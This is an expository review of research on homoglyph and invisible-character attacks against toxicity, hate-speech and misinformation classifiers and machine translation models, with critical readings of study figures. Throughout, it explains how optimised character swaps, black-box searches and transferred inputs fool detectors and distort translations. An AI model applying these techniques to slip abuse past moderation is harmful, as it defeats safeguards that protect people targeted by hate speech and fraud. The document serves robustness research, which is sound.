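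The 75% figure is the maximum across three methods, so the figure for homoglyphs alone may be lower. The paper plots a separate curve for homoglyphs but doesn't give its values in the text. It states that homoglyphs harmed every model in the study and that the harm grew with the budget. In the paper's most striking example of a toxicity classifier failing, an insult's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, but the changes were extra letters and backspaces, not homoglyphs.

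Even on a graph, comparing the methods at the same budget is a little unfair, because one unit allows a single homoglyph, a deletion that adds two characters, or a reordering that adds ten.

The researchers repeated the test with 50 sentences on Google's Perspective API, which publishers and platforms use to score comments for toxicity, and reported that it was also vulnerable. With a sample that small, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for the 250 sentences in the IBM test. Both tests used only toxic sentences, so they measured recall but not whether homoglyphs make a classifier flag more harmless posts.

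Jigsaw, the Google unit that operates Perspective, will keep the service running until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. It won't help users move to another service. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the test on Perspective.

### Entailment, names and emotions

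Boucher and colleagues also tested three other kinds of classifier. One was for textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this they used RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more text. In the untargeted test, on 500 examples, its accuracy fell significantly after a single change.

The targeted tests measured whether the search could make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. The table gives the success rate of the best method in each case, with five changes.

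| Task | Model | Texts | Possible targets | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | RoBERTa | 100 | 3 | 80.0% |
| Finding names of people, places and so on | BERT | 500 | 4 | 90.2% |
| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT | 500 | 6 | 79.2% |

These rates include cases that needed no attack, because the researchers tried every possible answer as the target, including the one the model already gave. Entailment has three possible answers, so the success rate was about 33% before the attack changed any letters. Emotion classification has six, so its starting rate was about 17%. The attack therefore raised the success rate more on emotions, where it reached 79.2%, than on entailment, where it reached 80.0%.

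The 90.2% for names is harder to interpret because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave the target label to at least one token. By that rule, a sentence that already mentions a person could count as a success for the label "person" without any change. They chose this rule because altered words split into varying numbers of tokens, which makes labels hard to compare one by one.

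As with IBM's classifier, homoglyphs may not have produced the highest rates. Invisible characters had no effect on the models for names and emotions, so the highest rates for those two models came from homoglyphs, reordering controls or deletions.

Boucher and colleagues also compared their methods with five earlier attacks that use visible changes, such as misspellings and synonyms. With a budget of ten, the hidden changes fooled the entailment model about as often as the visible ones did, but human readers are much less likely to notice a homoglyph than a misspelling.

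### Misinformation classifiers at CheckThat! 2024

Such attacks are hard to compare because research groups rarely use the same test. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) found that almost every earlier experiment on misinformation detection used its own dataset, classifier and method of attack. The study introduced a common scoring system, BODEGA. The organisers of CheckThat! 2024, a competition at the European evaluation conference CLEF, used it for a task in which teams tried to fool misinformation classifiers with as few changes as possible.

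Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, entered a homoglyph attack. The SINAI team also used homoglyphs, according to its paper's title. All teams had to attack three models: BERT, RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text in both directions.

Roadhouse and colleagues' program first ranked the words by importance, hiding each in turn and measuring how much the classifier's score for its original answer fell. Starting with the most important word, it then generated up to 50 versions with lookalike characters in random positions and tried those with the fewest changes first. If none changed the classifier's answer, the program kept the most damaging version and moved on to the next word.

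BODEGA combines three scores, and values closer to 1 are better for the attacker. The first is the share of texts for which the classifier's answer changes. The character score measures how similar the original and altered texts are, based on how many single-character edits turn one into the other. The meaning score comes from BLEURT, a language model used to assess whether they mean the same thing. The table shows the results against BERT.

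| Kind of text | Average words | Success | Characters | Meaning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 misinformation | 27 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Claims for fact-checking | 38 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Propaganda | 21 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Rumours | 253 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| News in a biased style | 605 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

(The character score of 0.77 for fact-checking is oddly low and may be a misprint.)

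The attack changed the classification of about nine in ten COVID-19 and news texts but little more than a third of rumours. Text length alone can't explain this pattern. Roadhouse and colleagues suggest that long texts are harder to attack because they need more changes, but the news texts are the longest and share the highest combined score. They also suggest that propaganda texts may be hard to attack because they are too short. They don't test other explanations.

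The meaning scores range from 0.56 to 0.77, well below 1, even though homoglyphs leave the wording intact for a human reader. This is probably because BLEURT is itself a language model with a tokeniser, so homoglyphs disrupt it as they do the classifiers. The competition's results support this explanation: the homoglyph entry came fifth out of six teams on the combined score, but second when human judges rated how well the texts had kept their meaning. BODEGA therefore probably underrates homoglyphs in settings where people will read the text.

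Roadhouse and colleagues compared the attack with four well-known attacks on the same texts. Against BERT, it had the best or joint-best combined score in three of the five categories, and the results against RoBERTa were similar. It never came first against the BiLSTM. One fact-checking text needed 14 changes to fool the BiLSTM but only two to fool either of the other models.

The researchers also tried replacing only letters near the beginning and end of each important word. In all five categories, this succeeded less often than replacing letters at random positions. For example, it succeeded with 78% of the COVID-19 texts, compared with 91% for random positions. The random version had more combinations to choose from, which may be enough to explain its advantage.

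### Optimised and random swaps

The CheckThat! entry replaced characters at random positions inside words that the program had already identified as important, while VIPER could replace characters anywhere in the text. This makes a large difference when there are few changes.

Suppose a sentence has 60 letters and the classifier's answer depends on one five-letter insult. A search program can find the insult and disable it by swapping one letter. One random swap has about an 8% chance of altering the insult, and five have a 36% chance. A real classifier also uses the other words, so the figures would differ, but a random attacker needs many more swaps for the same effect.

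*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested random homoglyph swaps against a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text. With about 15 swaps per text, 13% of texts evaded detection. About 60 swaps raised that to 41%, and about 90 did no better. Boucher and colleagues needed no more than five swaps, although they tested different tasks and shorter texts. Running both kinds of attack on the same classifier and texts would give a fairer comparison.

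Results from optimised attacks are therefore close to a worst case. They show how badly a classifier can fail against an attacker with the right tools, but are weak evidence of how often it fails on posts by people who swap a few letters by instinct. These people may still fool it more often than random swaps would, because they know which word is the insult and will probably alter that one.

The attacker in these experiments also has access that few people have in practice. Someone who posts on a social network can't usually submit 350 versions of a sentence and get a toxicity score for each. They may learn only whether the post stayed up, and repeated attempts may get the account suspended. However, hiding the scores wouldn't help the platform much. When Boucher and colleagues gave their search program only the entailment model's final answers, it succeeded in 79.6% of cases, compared with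 80.0% when it also had the probabilities. Limiting the number of attempts looks more promising, though they didn't test this.

An attacker may also be able to avoid such limits by running the search on a different model and reusing the altered text. IBM's classifier is open source, so anyone can query a private copy as often as they like. Boucher and colleagues found that texts optimised against one commercial translation service also worsened another's translations. They didn't test whether altered texts carry over between toxicity classifiers in the same way.

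Most of these experiments are also limited because they feed the altered text straight to the model, whereas a platform may clean it first. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which tested detectors of machine-written text, concludes that Unicode attacks look strong in the literature because researchers leave out this step. On that view, a high success rate mostly reflects the lack of cleaning, not the quality of the classifier. The argument applies equally to toxicity filters. The results on Perspective are still relevant, because customers used that commercial service as it came, including any cleaning Google had built in.

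### Tests on newer classifiers

Most of the models above date from between 2018 and 2021. Later studies have tested newer ones, but usually with simpler attacks.

*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, ChatGPT, Meta's Llama 3 and several smaller classifiers on disguised text, without training any of them on the disguises. Their accuracy fell by 10.41 to 44.54 percentage points, depending on the system and the disguise. OpenAI's service classified 50.77% of the texts in the homoglyph category correctly, about the same as guessing.

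But that result may not apply to letters from other scripts. *ContiGuard* (2026), a later study with a similar design, has a category called "Homo", illustrated by the digit-for-letter spelling "id10t". If the 2024 study used the term in the same sense, OpenAI's service failed on such spellings. *ContiGuard*'s detectors are built on BERT, so their results don't show how a newer kind of model would perform.

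ChatGPT did better at classifying opinions as positive or negative in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024). The study replaced every letter in the words that carried the most sentiment with a lookalike. This did more harm than typing errors but less than replacing words with synonyms, and the study describes ChatGPT as relatively robust to it. The version tested is now several generations old.

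Training a classifier on altered text may not solve the problem. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition for detectors of machine-written text. Homoglyphs were the hardest attack to detect, with a detection rate of 49.2%, even though the teams had the code that produced them. The organisers say making a model robust to homoglyphs is still difficult without cleaning the text first.

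Nobody appears to have repeated the search by Boucher and colleagues on a toxicity classifier released in 2025 or 2026. Their results on IBM's classifier and Perspective are therefore historical, and it is unknown whether five well-chosen homoglyphs would defeat a current moderation system.

Some researchers have instead tried to make the tests more realistic. *NoisyHate* (2023) presents a benchmark for moderation systems based on disguised spellings that people had written online. Its creators used a BERT classifier to find the words that mattered most for each comment's toxicity and replaced them with these spellings. Some kinds of disguise, such as repeated letters, were much more common than others, so they oversampled the rarer ones. The benchmark can show which kinds defeat a classifier, but they don't appear in the proportions a platform would receive.

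## What does real hate speech written with homoglyphs look like, and do detectors catch it?

In the experiments above, researchers or their programs chose which letters to swap, but people who post abuse may choose differently. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) collected altered posts from Twitter (now X) and tested seven hate-speech detectors on them. They describe the collection, the Offensive Tweets with Homoglyphs dataset, as the first to consist of real texts full of homoglyphs.

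### Searching for altered words

Nobody can search for every possible spelling of every slur, so Cooper and colleagues started with the 41 English words that students at an American university had ranked as most offensive. These ranged from slurs against particular groups to general swear words and insults such as "loser". They replaced one letter at a time with each of its Cyrillic lookalikes from the confusables list. "Loser" gives four search terms, with a Cyrillic "о", "ѕ", "е" or "г" in place of the Latin letter. The "l" gives none because it had no Cyrillic counterpart in their table. Some other letters, such as "b" and "h", had two each. The 41 words produced 247 search terms.

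Some of these replacements are rough lookalikes that a reader would notice, such as "г" for "r", "п" for "n" or "ц" for "u", so the results aren't limited to near-perfect homoglyphs. The researchers used only Cyrillic because it is common in such posts and because Twitter left Cyrillic letters unchanged when it normalised search terms.

The search, run in December 2022, found at least one tweet for 156 of the 247 terms. Removing 2,254 duplicates, which more than one term had found, left 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts. The oldest dates from 19 February 2009, almost a decade before BERT, so people didn't start writing this way to defeat BERT-based detectors.

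### Seventeen unusual characters per tweet

A tweet needed only one Cyrillic letter to match a search term, but the average tweet contained 16.82 characters that Cooper and colleagues class as non-Latin. Their count excludes emojis but includes "í", a Latin letter with an accent.

| Kind of character | Different characters | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic lookalikes of Latin letters | 27 | 1,264,406 |
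| Other Cyrillic characters | 72 | 125,973 |
| All others | 1,182 | 136,346 |
| Total | 1,281 | 1,526,725 |

A random sample of 700 tweets had a slightly higher average, 17.22, even though 92.43% of them were in English. Tweets written in Russian are therefore unlikely to explain the high average, and many writers must have altered ordinary words as well as the offensive one.

*The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025), a later study that mainly tests whether language models can repair such text, records the normal form of every altered word in 1,000 tweets from the same dataset. These tweets contain 2,433 altered spellings of 982 words, about two and a half per word. A keyword filter that listed only one disguised form of each word would therefore miss many of the others. In 172 of the spellings, every letter is a homoglyph.

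The three most common replacements were Cyrillic "е", "о" and "а", followed outside Cyrillic by "í" and the Greek letters sigma (σ, for "o") and alpha. Cooper and colleagues suggest that malicious users may prefer to replace vowels. But someone with no preference for vowels who replaced every letter that had a good lookalike would produce much the same ranking, because "e", "a" and "o" are among the most frequent letters in English and have near-perfect Cyrillic lookalikes.

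### What the tweets said

One of the researchers and an experienced annotator each labelled the 700 sampled tweets. They counted a tweet as hate speech if it was derogatory towards people, or promoted or justified hatred of them, because of a protected characteristic such as gender, ethnicity or religion. A slur counted when the writer used it to attack someone on such grounds. They agreed on 97.14% of the tweets. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94, unusually high for hate speech.

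They classed 281 tweets (40.14%) as hate speech. The table gives the targets, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Target | Share of hateful tweets | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 87.54% | 246 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 5.34% | 15 |
| A race or ethnic group | 3.91% | 11 |
| Disabled people | 1.42% | 4 |
| A religion | 1.07% | 3 |
| A nationality | 0% | 0 |

Almost all of the 700 tweets (97.71%) were offensive, meaning they contained profanity or rude language, including most of those that weren't hate speech. One tweet is a joke about a genie who grants three wishes and swears at a man who asks for three more genies. A lookalike replaces the "c" in the swear word. A detector therefore has to recognise the disguised words and then decide whether the writer is attacking anyone.

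The proportions depend on the word list used in the search, and Twitter may have removed racist posts more thoroughly than misogynistic ones before December 2022. The sample has only 11 tweets about race and three about religion, too few to show how well detectors find disguised hate speech of those kinds.

### Seven detectors, three versions of each tweet

Cooper and colleagues tested seven openly available detectors zero-shot, which means without training them on any of these tweets. All seven build on BERT or RoBERTa:

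- Model 1 learned from a collection of 58 million tweets.
- Model 2 learned from comments with labels for hatred of LGBTQ+ people and of nationalities.
- Model 3 learned from Twitter and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.
- Models 4 to 7 learned from the same 11 datasets of English hate speech. Models 5, 6 and 7 also had one, two and three rounds of additional examples from people who were trying to fool a detector.

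The researchers tested each detector on three versions of the tweets: the originals, a version in which a script had replaced the Cyrillic lookalikes with Latin letters, and a version in which they had also restored all the remaining characters by hand. Because the wording stays the same, any difference in a detector's results comes from the characters. The last column of the table shows each detector's results after training on some of the original tweets.

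| Model | F1, original | F1, Cyrillic restored | F1, all restored | F1, original, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Changing only the Cyrillic lookalikes back to Latin letters produced most of the gain for every detector, partly because the search could only find tweets that contained Cyrillic lookalikes.

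Homoglyphs reduced Model 1's recall the most. It found about 6 of the 281 hateful tweets as originally written (recall 0.02) and about 135 with all the letters restored (recall 0.48). Restoring the letters therefore let it find roughly 129 more, but it still missed about 146.

### How much the repair achieved

Cooper and colleagues say that restoring the letters "dramatically improved detection", which is true for Model 1. Their 2025 paper puts the drop in performance from homoglyphs at 56%, but that figure matches only Model 1, whose F1 was 0.56 lower on the original tweets than on the restored ones. For the other six models, the difference was between 0.16 and 0.43.

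As a baseline, a program that flagged every tweet would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4014, the share of hateful tweets in the sample. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.4014 / 1.4014, or 0.57. None of the seven detectors reached that F1 on the original text. After full restoration, all seven exceeded it, but Models 1, 4 and 5 did so by only 0.02 to 0.05.

These three differ greatly in ways that their F1 scores don't show. The next table gives estimates of how many tweets Models 1 and 4 flagged, based on their published precision and recall.

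| Detector and text | Hateful tweets flagged (of 281) | Other tweets flagged (of 419) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, original | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| Model 1, all restored | 135 | 32 | 74% |
| Model 4, original | 129 | about 150 | 56% |
| Model 4, all restored | 275 | about 320 | 53% |
| Flag every tweet | 281 | 419 | 40% |
| Flag no tweets | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Model 1 became useful, though it missed half the hate speech. Model 4 found nearly all the hate speech, but only because it flagged almost 600 of the 700 tweets. Its accuracy fell from 56% on the original text to 50% with the Cyrillic letters restored and 53% with everything restored. The researchers don't analyse the false alarms, but swearing is a likely cause. Restoring the letters also reveals swear words in tweets that aren't hate speech, and a detector that treats profanity as a sign of hatred will then flag them.

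Model 6 had the highest F1 on the original text, 0.52, but it was not much better than chance at telling hateful tweets from the others. It flagged about 57% of the hateful tweets and 43% of the others, while a coin toss would flag half of each.

Across Models 4 to 7, additional training on ordinary text helped mostly on the restored tweets, where the letters were readable. Accuracy on those tweets rose with each round of examples written to fool a detector, from 53% for Model 4 to 63%, 70% and 72%. On the original tweets, it was 56%, 58%, 57% and 63%. Restoring the letters improved accuracy for Models 5 to 7 but not for Model 4, the weakest of the four.

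### Training on the altered tweets

The researchers then trained each detector on the original tweets, with their homoglyphs intact. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the 700 tweets into five groups of 140 and testing on each group after training on the other four. Five of the seven detectors reached an F1 of at least 0.86.

They conclude that detectors can learn to recognise hate speech hidden by homoglyphs, including homoglyphs that the search terms didn't contain. That seems right, but learning to recognise the characters probably accounts for only part of the gain. Model 4 scored 0.88 on altered text after training, compared with 0.62 on perfectly restored text without training. Training must therefore have taught it something besides the homoglyphs, such as how these two annotators distinguished swearing from hate speech.

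In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues also trained four detectors on text that people had restored. Without training, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.71 on the restored tweets. With training, they scored 0.91 to 0.94 on the restored text and 0.70 to 0.88 on the original text, which contained homoglyphs. Much of the improvement thus occurred even when there were no homoglyphs to learn, and detectors trained on the original text still did somewhat worse than those trained on the restored text.

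Model 2 is the exception in the 2023 results, with an F1 of 0.41 and a recall of only 0.27 after the new training. The researchers suggest that its earlier training is the cause, because it covered kinds of hatred that are rare in the sample. This doesn't fully explain the result, since the same model scored 0.67 on the restored text without new training.

Cross-validation may also make the task easier than it would be on a live platform. The training and test tweets came from the same search, and most of the hateful ones attacked women. Accounts in the full dataset posted an average of nearly three matching tweets each. If some posted almost the same text repeatedly, one copy could be in the training set and another in the test set. The researchers removed tweets that several search terms had returned, but don't mention checking for near-copies. A test on tweets from new accounts and a later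 year would be more convincing.

### English tweets labelled as Czech

Homoglyphs also seem to have caused errors in Twitter's automatic language detection, which labelled 62.04% of the dataset as Czech and only 24.27% as English. For the annotated sample, Cooper and colleagues report that Twitter labelled 60.50% of the tweets as Czech and 21.00% as English, whereas the annotators judged 92.43% to be in English.

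The exact percentages are doubtful. The percentages for the full dataset add up to about 102.5%. Those for the 700-tweet sample come in steps of half a percentage point, which would be 3.5 tweets, so they may describe a smaller set. But errors of this size wouldn't change the main finding.

It isn't clear why the system chose Czech, which is written in Latin letters. Czech does use "í", but that character occurs 26,246 times in the dataset, so it can appear in at most 29% of the tweets, less than half the share that Twitter labelled as Czech. Twitter labelled only about 5% of the tweets as Russian, although Russian uses most of the substituted letters.

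These mistakes could matter even if the hate-speech detector is good. A platform that uses the language label to choose a detector might send English abuse to one trained on Czech, though Cooper and colleagues didn't test whether Twitter worked this way. Researchers who collect English tweets by Twitter's label would miss about three quarters of this dataset, and would therefore underestimate how often people write with homoglyphs.

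### New characters every year

The tweets cover almost 14 years, and Cooper and colleagues (2025) found homoglyphs new to the dataset in every year from 2009 to 2022. They argue that a fixed conversion table will therefore go out of date.

The number of different characters in a collection rises as more text is added, so new characters don't necessarily mean that people were trying to get around a filter. A count of new characters per thousand tweets would show whether writers were experimenting more. Unicode also gained characters during those years, and phones and websites made unusual ones easier to type or copy.

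The 27 Cyrillic lookalikes in the dataset account for 82.82% of all occurrences of unusual characters, and 1,254 other characters account for the rest. A table that covered only those 27 would correct most of the individual letters but leave many words partly disguised.

### Homoglyphs among other disguises

Because Cooper and colleagues searched only for homoglyphs, their dataset can't show how often people choose them over other disguises. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied altered spellings more broadly in *Perturbations in the Wild*. They collected about 18 million texts from nine sources, including Wikipedia discussions, Reddit, news comments and search queries, and used a program called ANTHRO to extract more than 600,000 altered spellings.

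ANTHRO looks for spellings that sound alike:

1. It gives each spelling a code based on its sound. The code keeps the beginning of the word, leaves out later vowels and turns consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530.
2. It treats some characters as the letters they resemble, such as "0" as "o" and "@" as "a".
3. It groups spellings with the same code and keeps those that are only a few single-character edits apart. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" share a code and differ by two added letters.

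The results include repeated letters, hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), changed consonants ("republikan") and capitals that reveal another word ("democRATs"). Many of these changes make the word more expressive as well as harder for a filter to match. A homoglyph adds no joke or emphasis because readers aren't meant to notice it.

Le and colleagues also checked whether real people write the spellings that attack programs generate. They had each program disguise offensive words and looked for the new spellings in 34 million news comments and on Reddit. On Reddit, they used only five offensive words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had written it.

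| Program | Main kind of disguise | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typing errors and other small edits | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.10% |
| VIPER | Accented letters | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | Homoglyphs | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | Spellings taken from real texts | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |

These figures suggest that the accented letters and homoglyphs used in many laboratory attacks are rare in practice. Eger and colleagues made their random replacements with a program called VIPER.

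Cooper and colleagues searched Twitter for 247 altered words and found 156 of them (63%). This seems to conflict with the other study's results, but a term counted on Twitter if a single person had ever used it there, whereas the Reddit test required 50 people. The two studies also tested different characters, and news sites may have blocked or corrected unusual ones before publishing a comment. Both results are possible if a small minority of writers use homoglyphs, because on a platform as large as Twitter they would still produce tens of thousands of examples.

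ANTHRO may also undercount homoglyphs. To group an altered word with the original, it has to match each character to the letter it stands for. Le and colleagues give digits and keyboard symbols as examples, so the program may have missed some Cyrillic swaps.

Human-written disguises in general hurt detectors less than homoglyphs did in Cooper's tests. When Le and colleagues randomly replaced a quarter to a half of the text in 200 toxic comments with ANTHRO's spellings, the score of Google's Perspective API fell from 0.95 to between 0.90 and 0.82. They call this score precision, but it is presumably the share of comments that Perspective caught, since all of them were toxic. Perspective's detection rate fell more in *NoisyHate*, from 81.4% to 67.2%, when the word that mattered most in each comment was altered. Crowd workers had checked that the spellings in this benchmark looked natural, but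 few are likely to be homoglyphs in the strict sense, because its categories are repeated letters, missing letters, special characters and two kinds of unusual capitals.

### Prevalence and intent

The researchers searched for homoglyphs, so every tweet in the dataset contains one. The 40.14% is therefore the share of hate speech among tweets with altered offensive words. It doesn't measure what share of hate speech contains homoglyphs, or what share of homoglyph users post hate speech.

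Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier survey that counted an average of 419,000 slurs against women on Twitter every day. Their own dataset covers almost 14 years and contains about a fifth as many tweets. Their search missed any tweet in which every offensive word had two or more altered letters, or a lookalike from outside Cyrillic, and it couldn't return tweets that Twitter or the writers had deleted. The true number of tweets with disguised slurs is therefore higher, but judging by this rough comparison, most people who posted slurs on Twitter probably wrote them in plain letters.

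The dataset contains only tweets that were still online when the researchers searched, 90,788 in all. It shows that some disguised hate speech stayed up, but not what share Twitter caught. It also doesn't show that homoglyphs kept these tweets from being removed, since many slurs in plain letters stayed up too. Measuring that effect would require comparing removal rates for similar posts with and without homoglyphs, probably using the platform's own records.

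The writers' motives are just as uncertain. Cooper and colleagues say that people use homoglyphs to avoid detection, which plausibly explains hiding one letter of a slur but explains less well why so many writers altered ordinary words too. They may have pasted whole sentences into a conversion tool, or wanted to stop software from recognising repeated posts. Some may have been avoiding other users' lists of muted words rather than Twitter's moderation. The instructions for crowd workers in *NoisyHate* list attracting attention and making jokes, as well as avoiding filters, as reasons for altered spellings. Di Cristofaro studied posts by fashion brands that contained hundreds of styled letters but no slurs. A moderator who treated every unusual character as a sign of abuse would flag these advertisements.

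### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The tweets in Cooper's dataset end in December 2022, and the researchers published only the tweets' ID numbers, partly because of Twitter's rules on sharing data. Anyone who wants the text must retrieve it from the platform, where more of the tweets may disappear each year.

More recent work on evasion treats homoglyphs as one tactic among several or focuses on other tactics. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) lists new code words, deliberate misspellings and hatred that the writer only implies. *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), from the online-extremism research network VOX-Pol, reports that far-right accounts on TikTok used coded language, notably emojis, numbers and symbols, to evade moderation and strengthen group identity. Restoring the original letters doesn't reveal what a code word or emoji means, so a platform that solved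 the homoglyph problem would still face these tactics.

On Chinese platforms, people use lookalikes for purposes other than hate speech. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the technology companies Baidu and JD Technology, describes how people who advertise fraud, gambling or pornography replace keywords with lookalikes or with words that sound the same, split Chinese characters into their parts, and insert emojis. This is a useful account of what moderators deal with, but the messages in the benchmark are synthetic, so it doesn't measure how common each trick is.

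*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on disguised Chinese abuse. The 12 models include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 980 texts come from existing collections of Chinese posts, but the researchers added the disguises using rules. One method splits a character into its parts, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Another replaces those parts with lookalikes from a different script, in this case the Japanese letters カロ. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified the originals 99.13% of the time.

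On average across all the models, the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. These averages include tests in which the models saw the text as a picture. Disguising the words that made a text harmful impaired detection more than disguising the words around them, and disguising both impaired it the most.

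For comparison, the homoglyphs in Cooper's tweets lowered the seven older detectors' recall by 26 to 62 percentage points. Homoglyphs seem to affect the newer models much less, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the tests differ in language, type of disguise and proportion of altered characters.

The models in Wang and colleagues' study were also less stable than the averages suggest. They kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text, yet their overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so many other decisions must have changed from wrong to right. Some of this instability may be due to difficult labels. The models had to choose among four categories, including one for texts too ambiguous to judge, and agreement between the two annotators was low (a kappa of 0.333) before they resolved their differences.

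## What do homoglyphs do to machine translation?

In 2021, Google Translate's English-to-Russian service correctly translated "paypal" as "PayPal". When Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", the service returned "папа", the Russian word for father.

The researchers could see the model's input and output, but not how it produced the translation. They describe a general mechanism: the software around a model may copy unknown words into the translation. This doesn't explain "папа" very well, since copying would have left some form of "paypal" in the output. The model may instead have failed to recognise the brand name and worked from some of its letters. "Paypal" without the "y" and the "l" is "papa", which in Cyrillic is "папа". This is also a guess, which only someone with access to Google's model from 2021 could check. The input was a single word, so the model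 had no context to correct the mistake.

### How one damaged word affects a sentence

A word altered by homoglyphs affects a classifier's output only if it changes which label the classifier picks from a short list, but a translation model has to produce a whole sentence. The model turns the source text into vectors, then generates the translation one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already generated. If it doesn't recognize an altered word, it may copy all or part of the word, omit it, or mistranslate it. A wrong word then becomes part of the context for the next one, so the error can spread.

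Boucher gives an example with one homoglyph each in "just", "believe" and "she": "I ϳust can't belіeve where sһe was." Facebook's English–French model translated the plain sentence correctly, but its translation of the altered one means roughly "I believe that I can't underestimate the place where the scribe e was." The translation omits "just", changes "can't believe" to "believe", and adds "underestimate", which corresponds to nothing in the English. "She" becomes "le scribe e", perhaps because the model could still recognize the "s" and the "e" on either side of the foreign letter.

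The translation can also repeat words. After the researchers put invisible characters into "The technology is there to do it", the French output contained the non-word "chnologie" twice and "environnement" three times.

### BLEU

Most translation studies measure quality with BLEU, a score that Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It compares a machine translation with a reference translation by a person and counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words they share:

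BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on. A word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating a correct word doesn't help. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score if the machine translation is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise.

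In an example from Boucher and colleagues, the reference translation of "And I think about my father" is "Et je pense à mon père." With one invisible character inside "about", Facebook's model translated the sentence as "Et je pense que c'est un bout de course pour mon père." This output has 13 words, counting "c'est" as one word and the full stop as another.

| Sequence length | Sequences in the output | Also in the reference |
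|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 13 | 6 |
| 2 words | 12 | 4 |
| 3 words | 11 | 2 |
| 4 words | 10 | 0 |

The zero would make the whole score zero, so programs commonly count it as half a match. BP is 1 because the output is longer than the reference. The score is then 100 × (6/13 × 4/12 × 2/11 × 0.5/10)^(1/4), or 19.3, the figure the researchers report.

Their full example uses up to five invisible characters. The translations back into English below are approximate.

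| Invisible characters | BLEU | What the French output means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it's an end of the run for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that the worry about my body fat worries it. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's. |
| 4 | 1.9 | "I think that a", surrounded by many repetitions of "parent" |
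| 5 | 0.9 | "And" repeated dozens of times, then fragments |

The translation mentions body fat because an invisible character had split "father" into "fat" and "her". A homoglyph can split a word in a similar way, but it also removes one of the original letters.

The outputs for three and four characters have the same BLEU score, but they would affect a reader very differently. Anyone can see that a string of "parent" is a malfunction, but the sentence about souls is fluent French, and someone who doesn't know the original has no reason to doubt it. BLEU doesn't distinguish between the two because it measures how much wording a translation shares with the reference. It can also give a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference, so researchers usually compare averages over many sentences.

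By the same calculation, the French translation of the sentence with three homoglyphs scores about 6 against the model's translation of the plain sentence. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration.

### Facebook's English–French model

Boucher and colleagues ran their main translation test on an English-to-French model that Facebook had published as part of Fairseq, its open-source toolkit. They used 500 English sentences with French reference translations. They ran the same kind of search as for the classifiers, allowing zero to five changes per sentence. The search took an average of 432 seconds per sentence, compared with 18 for IBM's toxicity classifier.

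Homoglyphs lowered the model's BLEU score, and the score fell further as more substitutions were allowed. The paper reports the homoglyph scores only as a curve on a graph. It claims, for all four methods together, that a single change can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three changes can "functionally" break most models.

The search looked for the version whose translation differed most from the translation of the plain sentence, measured in single-character edits, rather than the version with the lowest BLEU score. A very long output needs many edits, so this rule favours swaps that make the model repeat itself. Some of the spectacular failures may therefore be a result of the rule. Swaps chosen without a search program might more often produce a translation with one or two wrong words, which could be harder to notice.

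The test was also untargeted. The paper's one example of a precise and damaging mistranslation uses a reordering control character instead of homoglyphs. The reader saw "Send money to account 1234", but the model received the digits as 4321 and produced a French instruction to send money to account 4321. Homoglyphs don't let an attacker choose the mistranslation in this way, because they hide letters from the model without putting a chosen message in their place.

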